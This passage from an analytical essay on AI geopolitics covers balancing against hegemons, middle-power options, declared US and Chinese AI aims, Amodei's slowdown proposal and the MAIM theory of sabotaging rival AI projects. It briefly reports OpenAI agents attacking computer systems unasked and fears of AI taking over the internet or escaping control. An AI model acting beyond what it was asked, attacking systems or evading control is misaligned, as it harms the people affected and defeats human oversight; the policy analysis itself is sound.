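Russia fits the theory less well. Waltz warned in 2000 that NATO's expansion would push Russia towards China, and the two declared a partnership with "no limits" in February 2022. China has since bought Russian oil and sold Russia parts useful for weapons, but has not sent troops to fight in Ukraine. Russia's military spending rose to about 7 percent of its output in 2024, mainly because of that war. Russia's invasion of Ukraine also led Finland and Sweden to balance against it by joining NATO after decades of neutrality or non-alignment. Walt's theory would predict their response, because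 Russia is weaker than the United States but much closer to them and more aggressive.

Scholars disagree about whether unipolarity has ended. In the *Foreign Affairs* exchange *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), critics of Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the existence of balancing matters more than its intensity, and that growing pressure on Washington shows unipolarity is ending. This test seems too easy to pass, since North Korea also arms itself against the United States but is not considered a great power. Toft, in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, sees a shift to a world with two great powers. *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the 21st Century* (2016) calls counting poles a flawed way to track changes in power. The criticism is fair, because a count of poles does not show that the United States still has far greater worldwide reach than China but less freedom of action near Taiwan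 than it once had.

### When balancing fails

The conditions that prevented or defeated balancing against Qin and the United States overlap, but with important differences:

| Condition | Qin, third century BCE | United States after 1991 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The leader is much stronger than any single rival | Yes, after its great victory over Zhao in 260 BCE | Yes |
| Other states fear a neighbour more than the leader | Often | Yes, in Europe and much of East Asia |
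| The leader can reward states that stay out of a coalition | Yes, with bribes and separate deals | Yes, with trade and protection |
| Possible rivals are slow to reform or have troubles at home | Yes | Yes, especially Russia and Japan |
| Conquest makes the leader stronger | Yes | No |
| Major states can survive without balancing | No | Yes, through their own nuclear weapons or an ally's |

The first four conditions can stop a coalition from forming even when its members would gain from it, and the last two determine how much the lack of a coalition harms them. Qin's rivals had strong reasons to unite and lost their independence because they did not. China had little need for allies in the 1990s, and it could wait because the United States neither conquered it nor stopped its economy from growing. Late balancing can still work if the leader leaves its rivals intact until then.

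## What other states could do to offset an AI leader

China had decades to catch up with the United States after 1991, but states facing an AI leader might have only months. By the time they agreed on a response, the leader could be too far ahead for it to work.

### Months to fall behind, years to build

How well other states could offset an AI leader depends on how large the gap is, how fast it opens, whether they can see it, and whether they can join forces. At the end of 2026, the gap in models is small enough for China to keep up, but the gap in computing power is much larger. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, while the whole European Union has less than 5 percent.

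The speed has no good precedent. Qin took more than a century to get from its first major reforms to its final conquests, so its rivals had several generations in which to unite. In an intelligence explosion, by contrast, a rival six months behind could see the leader's advantage grow from twofold to nearly ninefold in about five months. Most of what the rival could build in response takes years:

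| What a state might build | Example | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large AI data centre, after approval | United States | 24 months |
| Large AI data centre, after approval | Germany | 42 months |
| Connection to the power grid | Britain outside Scotland | Sometimes five years or more |
| Advanced chip plant | TSMC's first in Arizona, from announcement to mass production | About four and a half years |
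| First atomic bomb | Britain, from its decision in 1947 | Nearly six years |
| Nuclear missile submarines | France, from its first bomb test to its first patrol | Twelve years |

If the largest data centres keep doubling in capacity every seven months, a German site designed to match today's largest would open in 42 months with about 1/64 of the capacity of the largest one at that time.

Governments can work much faster in an emergency. Germany built terminals for imported gas within ten months in 2022, and OpenAI powered up the first phase of its Texas data centre in thirteen months. But ten months would still be too slow if the gap opened in five months, so states would have to start building before they knew they needed to.

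Other states might also fail to notice how far behind they are. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show the abilities of an unreleased model inside it. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* describes a US executive order that gives the government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before their public release. A month matters little at today's pace, but if capability doubled every month, the models other governments could see would always be half as capable as the ones Washington had.

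### Copying the leader and using its AI well

The cheapest response is to let the leader pay for the research and then copy the results, as Chinese AI companies partly do. Armies can do this too. Ryan (2026) writes in *Fast Following* that lessons from modern wars now spread within weeks, but that Western militaries are still slow to copy and improve on what works.

Copying gets harder if the leader keeps its best models to itself. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* goes further and claims that once AI has automated most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. That would follow only if nothing leaked to the follower and research did not get much harder as it advanced.

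Countries can also concentrate on using AI. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) advise middle powers such as Britain, Japan and Canada to compete at adopting frontier AI in their governments and economies. This fits Jeffrey Ding's history of electricity and machine tools, and it costs far less than building a frontier model. But it also makes a country more dependent, since hospitals that make good use of American models lose more if Washington cuts them off. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht therefore recommends buying the best models from several foreign suppliers and also keeping weaker models built at home.

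### National AI programmes

South Korea has probably got the most for its money so far. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that the country's science ministry counted eight notable South Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese ones. The Korean models are still well behind the best.

Japan has a narrower aim. Its Noetra project, with investment from 44 companies and organisations, is developing models for robots and factories, where Japanese firms have decades of data. Noetra plans to finish its main robotics model around the 2030 fiscal year. It will train on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the United States could stop the project by refusing to license the chips.

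The European Union has moved more slowly. In February 2025 it announced a plan that included €20 billion for very large AI data centres, which it calls gigafactories. It opened the tender in July 2026, offering up to €10 billion of public money and hoping to attract at least €20 billion from investors. The first sites should start work around mid-2028. The combined €30 billion is about a twentieth of what five American companies may spend on data centres and other capital projects in 2026 alone.

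None of these programmes could offset a growing lead, but they could limit the harm from being cut off. A tax office can run on a year-old model, but protecting a power grid from the newest hacking tools might require a much better one. Experts at a June 2026 workshop, summarised in Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, thought many governments had not worked out which of their needs "good enough" AI could meet.

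### A frontier model built by middle powers together

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that a group of democracies could build their own frontier model for about $500 billion over four years. The project would need around 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, more than a hundred times as many as Noetra plans to use. Buying and housing the chips would account for up to $300 billion of the budget. Leicht stresses that these are rough guesses.

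Leicht's most likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia, which could afford the $125 billion a year, about half a percent of their combined output. Holding the group together would be harder. Leicht expects Washington to make separate offers to individual members, much as Qin did to its rivals, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American protection. To discourage members from leaving, the group would have to make them hand over most of their money and staff at the start, with no right to take them back.

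The project would also have to buy its chips from an American company while competing with American laboratories. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises Leicht's essay for its honesty about the costs but worries that it could become an argument for doing nothing.

Under a more modest proposal from Brookings, Europe, Japan and South Korea would share some training runs and computing power and promise to buy each other's AI for hospitals, railways and power grids. European public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. One percent of that would give the group's suppliers €20 billion a year, twice the public money in the gigafactory tender.

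Europe has tried to compete with dominant American companies before, with mixed results. Airbus became a serious competitor to Boeing because one company was responsible for building the aircraft and had firm orders for them. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, spent years on technical standards and produced no rival to the American cloud companies.

### Buying from China

A state that fears dependence on the United States can use Chinese AI, and many already do. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) treats African developers' choice of model as a practical matter of cost, access and control. Free Chinese models do well on all three.

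The United States and China are each recruiting other countries into AI partnerships. By September 2026, 24 signatories had joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI supply chains. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined both. Reuters then reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to tell governments that Pax Silica was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is unclear whether Washington sent the letter, but Brookings points out that its wording could also cover a joint project among American allies.

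Forethought suggests that the middle powers could threaten to offer their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead if the United States refused to share frontier AI. The threat would be powerful if Washington believed it, but South Korea and Japan would find it hard to make credible because they rely on American forces partly for protection against China. A country that carried out the threat might also exchange one dominant supplier for another.

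### Bargaining with what the leader needs

The United States still needs Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese chip factories, South Korean memory and Japanese chemicals. A sudden loss of new chips would hurt the country quickly, because so much of its computing power is new. If American computing power doubled every seven months, about 70 percent of the total a year from now would come from chips not yet installed.

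The suppliers' position is weaker than it looks. ASML builds the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, where American law applies. The United States could also cut off a supplier's access to AI models the same day. And the threat may work only once, as the experts at the Stanford workshop warned, because a threatened customer will look for other suppliers.

Countries with spare electricity can offer AI companies a place to build data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its lifetime, more than doubling its electricity price would. A country that can connect a data centre a year sooner could therefore trade that speed for guaranteed access to the models run there.

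Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, thinks such bargains would trap Europe further, because they would tie its industry to American laboratories while giving those laboratories permits, subsidies and tax breaks. The objection has force, because a host government couldn't make the company keep supplying new models, even if it seized the building and the chips. The bargain looks better if the host also owns some of the computing power and can run other models on it.

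### New nuclear forces

Nuclear weapons could limit what the leader did with its advantage in AI, though they would not close the gap. Forethought advises middle powers to maintain their second-strike capability as a source of bargaining power. Among the American allies it has in mind, only Britain and France have nuclear weapons, and Britain takes its missiles from a stock it shares with the United States. France makes its own missiles and plans to spend roughly €54 billion on its nuclear forces between 2024 and 2030, which is far less per year than Leicht's joint AI project would cost.

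Japan, South Korea and Germany could probably build a bomb faster than Britain did, but they would have to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That would risk sanctions, the loss of American protection, and an attack before the weapons were ready. South Korea is the most likely to try, since 71 percent of South Koreans favoured their country having its own nuclear weapons in a 2022 Chicago Council survey. But a new arsenal would be small, and small arsenals are the most likely to become vulnerable to a country with a large lead in AI.

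### Four futures for middle powers

A country's best choice among these options depends on how AI develops. In the October 2026 Carnegie paper on middle powers, Winter-Levy and two colleagues sort the possibilities by how fast AI progresses and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap alternatives.

"Chokepoint World" is the scenario in which progress is fast and the gap between American and Chinese AI is large. Huge amounts of computing power bring dramatic gains, American laboratories stop rivals from training on their models' answers, and export controls keep China short of chips, so the gap grows rapidly. The other three scenarios, "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Adopt for Advantage", cover slower progress, a smaller gap, or both.

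If cheap models keep up with the best ones, countries can get good AI from many suppliers, and their main risk is adopting it too slowly. If the gap is large but progress is slow, they have time to negotiate for access or develop something to trade. Chokepoint World, where the gap is large and progress is fast, is the hardest for them because they lack good substitutes and have little time to negotiate or build leverage.

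At the end of 2026, progress seems fast and the gap fairly small. This may not last, because faster progress turns the same lag in months into a larger gap in capability. It could therefore produce Chokepoint World even if Chinese companies did not fall further behind in time.

Winter-Levy advises countries to look for chokepoints in the AI supply chain, which are useful in almost every future and most useful in the dangerous ones. Where the right choice is unclear, governments should keep their options open and hedge rather than wait for certainty. Taiwan invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before anyone knew how much AI would need them. The advice is sound, but few countries can follow it within the next few years, since Taiwan's investment took decades to make it indispensable.

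### A model of AI sovereignty

Clancy and Naugle tried to diagram the causes and effects by which a country gains or loses control of its own AI. In their model, demand for AI creates a shortage of chips, electricity, water or skilled workers. The shortage leads to investment, which adds capacity after a delay, and more capacity creates more demand. Because the delays differ, a country can have plenty of one input and still be held back by a lack of another. If it buys enough chips to use five gigawatts but has only two gigawatts of power, three fifths of the chips sit idle.

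Growth in this model follows an S-shaped curve, rapid at first and then levelling off as the country reaches its limits. The country can delay this slowdown by using foreign chips or workers. A rival can make it come sooner, for example by restricting supplies or stirring up local opposition to data centres. Each country's fear of the other also feeds an arms race.

The model helps a government find what limits it most, but it can't predict who will win or how long a lead will last. Clancy and Naugle call it preliminary, and they sketched its curves from their own expectations because they have not yet turned the diagram into a simulation. They also assume that national power in AI depends on total computing power, and leave out improvements in training methods. This is a serious gap because much recent progress has come from better algorithms. A country with modest computing power and excellent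 researchers would look weaker in the model than it is.

### Checking the leader or joining it

The best argument that other states can check an AI leader is that the leader depends on imports. The United States relies on foreign suppliers for its most advanced AI, and replacing the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML or South Korea's memory factories would take years. The supplier states would only need to agree on a few conditions, such as equal access for their companies, and be ready to slow deliveries together. They could do this without matching American models. Washington would lose far more without their cooperation than by meeting modest demands. China would keep competing whatever the suppliers did, so the United States would need to keep their cooperation.

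The opposite view is that smaller states will side with the leader because each gains more from access to its technology than from resistance. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends alignment with a superpower as one of four approaches. A junior partner gets the best technology quickly without paying to develop it, but it has less freedom and faces trouble if relations sour. Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent, which would make resistance harmful to them from the start.

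The events of 2026 fit the second view better. Within weeks of the Claude Mythos cut-off in June, the EU joined Pax Silica, although France had at first opposed it. But states that side with the leader can still prepare for a break with it. Japan and South Korea signed the pact and kept funding their own models, for a small fraction of what competing with the United States would cost.

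## Declared aims of AI dominance and how rival governments read them

A government deciding whether to join or resist the country leading in AI must first judge what that country wants. The obvious evidence is public statements by its officials, but many of these could describe any aim from selling more software to ruling the world.

### From China's 2017 plan to "Super Intelligence"

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan for the country to keep pace with the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's "primary" centre of AI innovation by 2030. The numerical targets are commercial, such as a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the 2017 exchange rate) by 2030. But the plan also calls for civilian laboratories and the military to share what they develop.

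Six weeks later Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". People who quote the remark usually leave out that he also said he would not want anyone to hold a monopoly, and promised that if Russia led, it would share its knowledge as it does its nuclear technology. Russia has never been close to leading in AI, so that promise has not been tested.

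In 2024, the US-China Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to Congress. In January 2025, President Trump made it official policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. In the AI Action Plan that July, he called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* quotes his prediction that breakthroughs in AI and other new technologies could "reshape the global balance of power".

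On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies accepted voluntary standards, including independent audits, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

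The same day, Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of an "era of Super Intelligence". Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that federal agencies now have to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications. The president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The new name makes American intentions harder to judge, because a foreign analyst who finds "Super Intelligence" in a Pentagon budget can't tell whether the money is for a chatbot that fills in forms or for a system far better than the best human strategists.

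### Market leadership, military superiority and control

A country leads the AI market if its companies sell most of the world's AI. It has military superiority if AI helps its forces beat any rival's, and it controls other governments if it can make them obey. A country can have one of these without the others. South Korean companies make most of the world's memory chips, yet South Korea relies on American troops for its defence. American military superiority has not given Washington control over Russia or China.

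The word "dominance" covers all three. So does Trump's announcement, which Rendall and colleagues quote, that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The January 2025 order lists economic and security purposes together in one sentence. The Chinese plan also mixes the two, in milder language.

American officials talk to foreign audiences mostly about the market. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, led the American delegation to a summit in New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he recalled that Vice President Vance had tried a year earlier to move the conversation from safety to opportunity. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) promised allies "cutting-edge and sovereign AI technologies" and rejected global governance of AI.

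The speech in New Delhi addressed other countries as a seller addresses customers. But four months later, the US government cut off every foreign user of Claude Mythos. A government that had heard the speech would reasonably give more weight to the cut-off.

### The security dilemma

Vague aims are dangerous partly because of the security dilemma, which John Herz named in 1950. When a state takes steps for its own safety, other states feel less safe and respond in kind. They can end up in an arms race even if all of them want only to be left alone.

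In a 1978 article, Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is much worse in some circumstances than in others, depending largely on whether other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones and whether it is easier to attack or to defend. One of his tests for whether attack or defence is easier is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack it.

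A simplified version of Lewis Fry Richardson's model of arms races shows why both questions matter. Suppose two countries each want $10 billion of forces for general safety, plus *r* dollars for every dollar the other spends on forces that could attack. If any weapon can be used for attack, each side reacts to everything the other buys, and spending settles at

10/(1 − r) billion dollars each.

If defence is cheap, each side spends $20 billion when *r* is 0.5 and $50 billion when *r* is 0.8. When *r* is 1 or more, spending keeps rising. But if both countries buy weapons that are clearly useful only for defence, neither has anything to react to, and each stays at $10 billion whatever the value of *r*.

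Combining the answers gives four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Others cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones | Most dangerous: even a state that wants only safety has reason to prepare to attack | States may arm against each other needlessly, but all can be safe |
| Others can tell them apart | A peaceful state can show that it is peaceful, but an aggressor has a good chance of winning | Safest |

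### Jervis's questions applied to AI

Governments mostly cannot distinguish a rival's AI built for attack from AI built for defence or civilian use. A model that engineers use to find and fix flaws in their own country's software can find the same flaws in a rival's. A data centre used to design medicines looks the same from above as one used to plan air strikes, and its owner can switch between the two within hours. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments can therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead.

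Some uses of AI are easier to recognise as defensive than others. If the United States used its best model to find flaws in widely used software and gave the fixes to everyone, including China, it would lose some ways of attacking China. An American promise to use the same model only for defence would reassure China much less, because China could not check it.

Whether AI favours attackers or defenders depends on the kind of conflict. Fearon expects AI to help defenders on land, and cheap countermeasures protect large nuclear arsenals fairly well. The balance in cyber conflict is unclear. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that AI will favour attackers by helping them invent biological weapons, though such weapons seem better suited to terror than to controlling another state.

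Beliefs can shape a country's plans as much as facts do. In 1914 most European generals planned to attack first because they thought it would win the war quickly, although machine guns and trenches favoured the defence. The belief that the first country to reach superintelligence will control the rest could also shape governments' plans, even if it is wrong, because they would see coming second as defeat.

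At the end of 2026, the United States and China can probably both be fairly safe, because each can still retaliate with nuclear weapons, even though neither can tell the other's intentions from its data centres. A fast intelligence explosion might end that safety, and official talk of "unchallenged" dominance could make both governments act as if it had already ended.

Jervis's theory explains how peaceful states can frighten each other. It offers little help if a state wants to dominate, since it would treat a rival's restraint as an opportunity. Jervis made this point himself in a 1976 book. Before choosing how to respond, a government needs to know whether its rival is frightened or greedy, because firmness can provoke a frightened state and concessions can encourage a greedy one.

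### How Beijing, Moscow and Europe have responded

Chinese officials have replied with governance proposals and complaints about hegemony. In October 2023 Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" and calls for equal rights to develop AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, which had more than 140 co-sponsors, on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. In July 2025, three days after Trump released the Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang warned in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed the cooperation organisation that China launched in 2026.

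These proposals also serve China's interests. A country that is short of advanced chips gains from any rule against withholding them, and China keeps tight control of AI at home. The word "hegemony" does not prove that Chinese leaders fear AI in particular, because the Chinese foreign ministry was already using it broadly in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, in a long paper accusing the United States of political, military, economic, technological and cultural hegemony. China's spending on its own chip industry is better evidence of its leaders' fears, and suggests that they worry about being cut off from foreign chips.

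Russia has hardly any AI industry, and its leaders also complain about dependence. In November 2023 Putin called a Western monopoly in AI dangerous and unacceptable, arguing that models trained in the West ignore Russian culture. A year later he announced a network for AI cooperation with the other BRICS countries, a more modest aim than ruling the world.

European governments have mostly read "dominance" as a commercial challenge from an ally. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 signatories, including China and the EU, endorsed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told the summit that global leadership was "still up for grabs". Europeans have since become more worried about losing access to American models, but no European government has suggested that the United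 States would use AI against it militarily.

Washington's response to Beijing has been inconsistent. Around the time of Xi's state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A hotline is a modest measure, but in a crisis it would let either government tell the other that an attack by runaway AI agents was an accident.

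### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks China is not racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This matters because American restraint might hand China the lead if China were already racing.

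They give several reasons to agree. Chinese leaders do not talk in public as if they were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Neither country has imposed the secrecy and controls of the early nuclear arms race. Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it allowed sales of H200 chips to China. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain if the government sees AI as a contest with a foreign enemy. In August 2026, for example, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

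Chinese policy documents support them. The "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council issued in August 2025, aims to put AI into factories, laboratories, hospitals and government offices. Its main target is more than 70 percent penetration for devices and agents that use AI by 2027, and 90 percent by 2030. Chinese companies also keep giving away their best models, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. A government that expected the winner of the race to rule the world would have good reason to stop these releases.

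People who disagree can point to what Chinese companies and scientists say. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said the company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. In 2023 Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, urged China to treat AGI like "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that produced the country's first nuclear weapons. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University, who work from Chinese sources, argue that China is pursuing AGI by several routes, including robots and designs based on the brain, and that Americans can miss these if they look only at large language models.

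Jacob Helberg, a member of the US-China Commission, told Reuters in 2024 that China was "racing towards AGI". He is now an under secretary of state and was part of the American delegation in New Delhi. But Zhu's proposed programme and the one from Helberg's commission are both weak as evidence, because each is advice that a rival could mistake for policy.

Translation can also make a government's aims unclear. In April 2023 China's Politburo told officials to value the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean "artificial general intelligence" in the Silicon Valley sense or "general-purpose AI", such as a chatbot that can do many tasks. The Politburo did not say which it meant.

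Spending is also ambiguous evidence of China's aims. In early 2025 Alibaba planned to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. Five American companies may together spend more than ten times as much on data centres and other capital projects in 2026 alone. The gap could mean that Chinese leaders are not trying to win, or that they cannot buy enough chips to try.

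Secrecy has also increased. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The export controls that China proposed in October 2026 would increase secrecy further, although they exempt technology that is already public.

China seems to be competing hard to use AI widely and to make its own chips, and some of its companies want to build superintelligence. There is little public evidence that the government has made superintelligence a national project, but it could start one quickly and would probably not announce it. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could itself persuade Chinese leaders that they have to race.

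### Amodei's case for slowing down without losing the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, tries to reconcile fear of moving too fast with fear of China. He gives two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI. The first is that progress has become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, because AI helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

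His plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they can check its safety promises. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent it. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

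The plan would also let democracies slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, Bauschard explains. Amodei argues that if China got ahead, it would take the safety risks that American companies avoid. Even if China controlled its AI, he says, it would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)".

Amodei hopes that slowing down could buy "even an extra year or two" for safety work, but by Raschka's count the American lead is only about three months. If American companies slowed by that much, they would use up the whole lead and gain at most about a quarter of the one year. The rest would have to come from Chinese cooperation, a larger American lead than Raschka counts, or measures that hold China back. Amodei also asks Washington for measures of this last kind, namely keeping chips and chipmaking machines from China.

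Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant factor that Washington could control. Chhabra also testified that Anthropic refuses to serve companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are from restricted countries such as China. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic writes that democracies "must lead" and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

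Beijing reacted within two days to the essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the Chinese commerce ministry treated it as more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI", although Amodei had published it on his personal website. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wants China's cooperation while seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

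Xiang has identified a real difficulty. Washington sees a bigger lead as time to make AI safe, but to Beijing it looks like time in which the United States could develop weapons that China cannot match. Chinese leaders have no way to confirm that American companies would use that time for safety. Amodei could reply that China has done little to earn trust either, and that the embedded evaluators he proposes might eventually let each side check the other.

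American critics attacked the essay for opposite reasons. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that any slowdown helps Beijing, while *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public.

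Bauschard makes the most important criticism for judging whether China could dominate. He accepts that the United States must keep up with China but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". A better model does not mine minerals, build aircraft or train soldiers. He also says Amodei contradicts himself by writing that AI may escape human control when he discusses safety, but that it obeys the Chinese government and wins its wars when he discusses China.

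The contradiction is less serious than it looks because Amodei treats these as separate dangers. China might lose control of its AI, or keep control and use it against others, and either would be bad. But Bauschard is right about the missing steps. Drones are a good example for Amodei to choose, since Chinese companies already make most of the world's small commercial drones, and better software would make each one more effective. This could plausibly help China win a war over Taiwan, but it would not let China dominate the United States, which could still threaten nuclear retaliation. In his one sentence about drones, Amodei does not explain how China would overcome that threat.

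Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomed the planned hotline with China and proposed American laws on testing, evaluators and speed limits. He still paired coordination on safety with export controls, a combination Beijing had rejected, and insisted that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

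## Sabotage and preventive attack against a leading AI project

A government that expects a rival to build superintelligence first, and does not trust the rival's account of its aims, could try to stop the project by force. This would be a preventive attack, which a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. If other states were willing to attack, a country could lose its AI lead before it gained any power from it.

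### Why a declining state might attack

Two states in a dispute can usually find a settlement that both prefer to war, because war destroys things they could have shared. But if one of them is gaining power quickly, the settlement may not last, because nobody can hold that state to its promises once it is stronger.

In a 2006 article, the political scientist Robert Powell worked out how large the shift in power has to be. War becomes likely when the expected shift is worth more than what both sides together save by keeping the peace. In a simple version, two states contest something worth *S*. The declining state would win a war today with probability p₁ and a later war with the lower probability p₂, and a war would cost the two sides c₁ and c₂. The declining state has reason to attack if

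(p₁ − p₂)S > c₁ + c₂.

Suppose the stake is worth 100, the declining state's chance of winning will fall from 50 to 20 percent, and war does 10 in damage to each side. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 50 − 10 = 40. If it waits, the rising state could expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a war and would settle for no less, leaving the declining state at most 30. The declining state therefore attacks, even though both sides would do better with a lasting equal split, because the shift is worth 30 and peace avoids only 20 in total damage. If its chance of winning fell only to 40 percent, the shift would be worth 10, and waiting would be safe.

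Each side might lose the full 100 in a nuclear war. No shift in power could be worth 200, so on these numbers nobody should start such a war deliberately. If sabotage carried a 5 percent risk of nuclear war, the expected loss would be about 10 for both sides together, well below 30. But the formula assumes that fighting settles the matter for good, whereas the owner of a damaged data centre can rebuild it. An attack that only delays the project by a year is worth much less.

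### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang based a theory of deterrence on this fear, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. Under MAIM, each great power threatens to disable any rival project that looks like a bid for sole control of superintelligence. The attacking power would begin with spying and covert interference, and might escalate to open attacks on data centres. The expectation of such a response should deter states from making the bid.

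They argued that this is already the default situation, whether or not anyone adopts it as a doctrine. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a popular version of the argument published in TIME, they only expect it to become the default. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give the reasons in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Leading AI projects need enormous, hot data centres that are hard to put underground. Most laboratories have weak security, and the chip supply chain is fragile. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it, so they would need no new instructions.

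A stable version would also require each state to see its rivals' projects well enough to know when they become dangerous. The states would need a shared idea of which activities would trigger sabotage. The main proposed red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. The facilities would have to stay vulnerable, and attacks would have to escalate slowly enough for the two sides to negotiate. This would be a demanding condition for the leading country, which would have to leave its most valuable project exposed to its rivals.

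Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The superpowers avoided war with each other during the Cold War because neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a standing threat to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that MAIM needs to work only for some years, until states can verify each other's restraint.

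### The three premises

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* provides the most useful test of the theory, which it reduces to three premises. For simplicity, the United States is assumed to lead and China to be considering an attack.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | A small lead could grow quickly once AI does the research | Nuclear weapons might still protect China |
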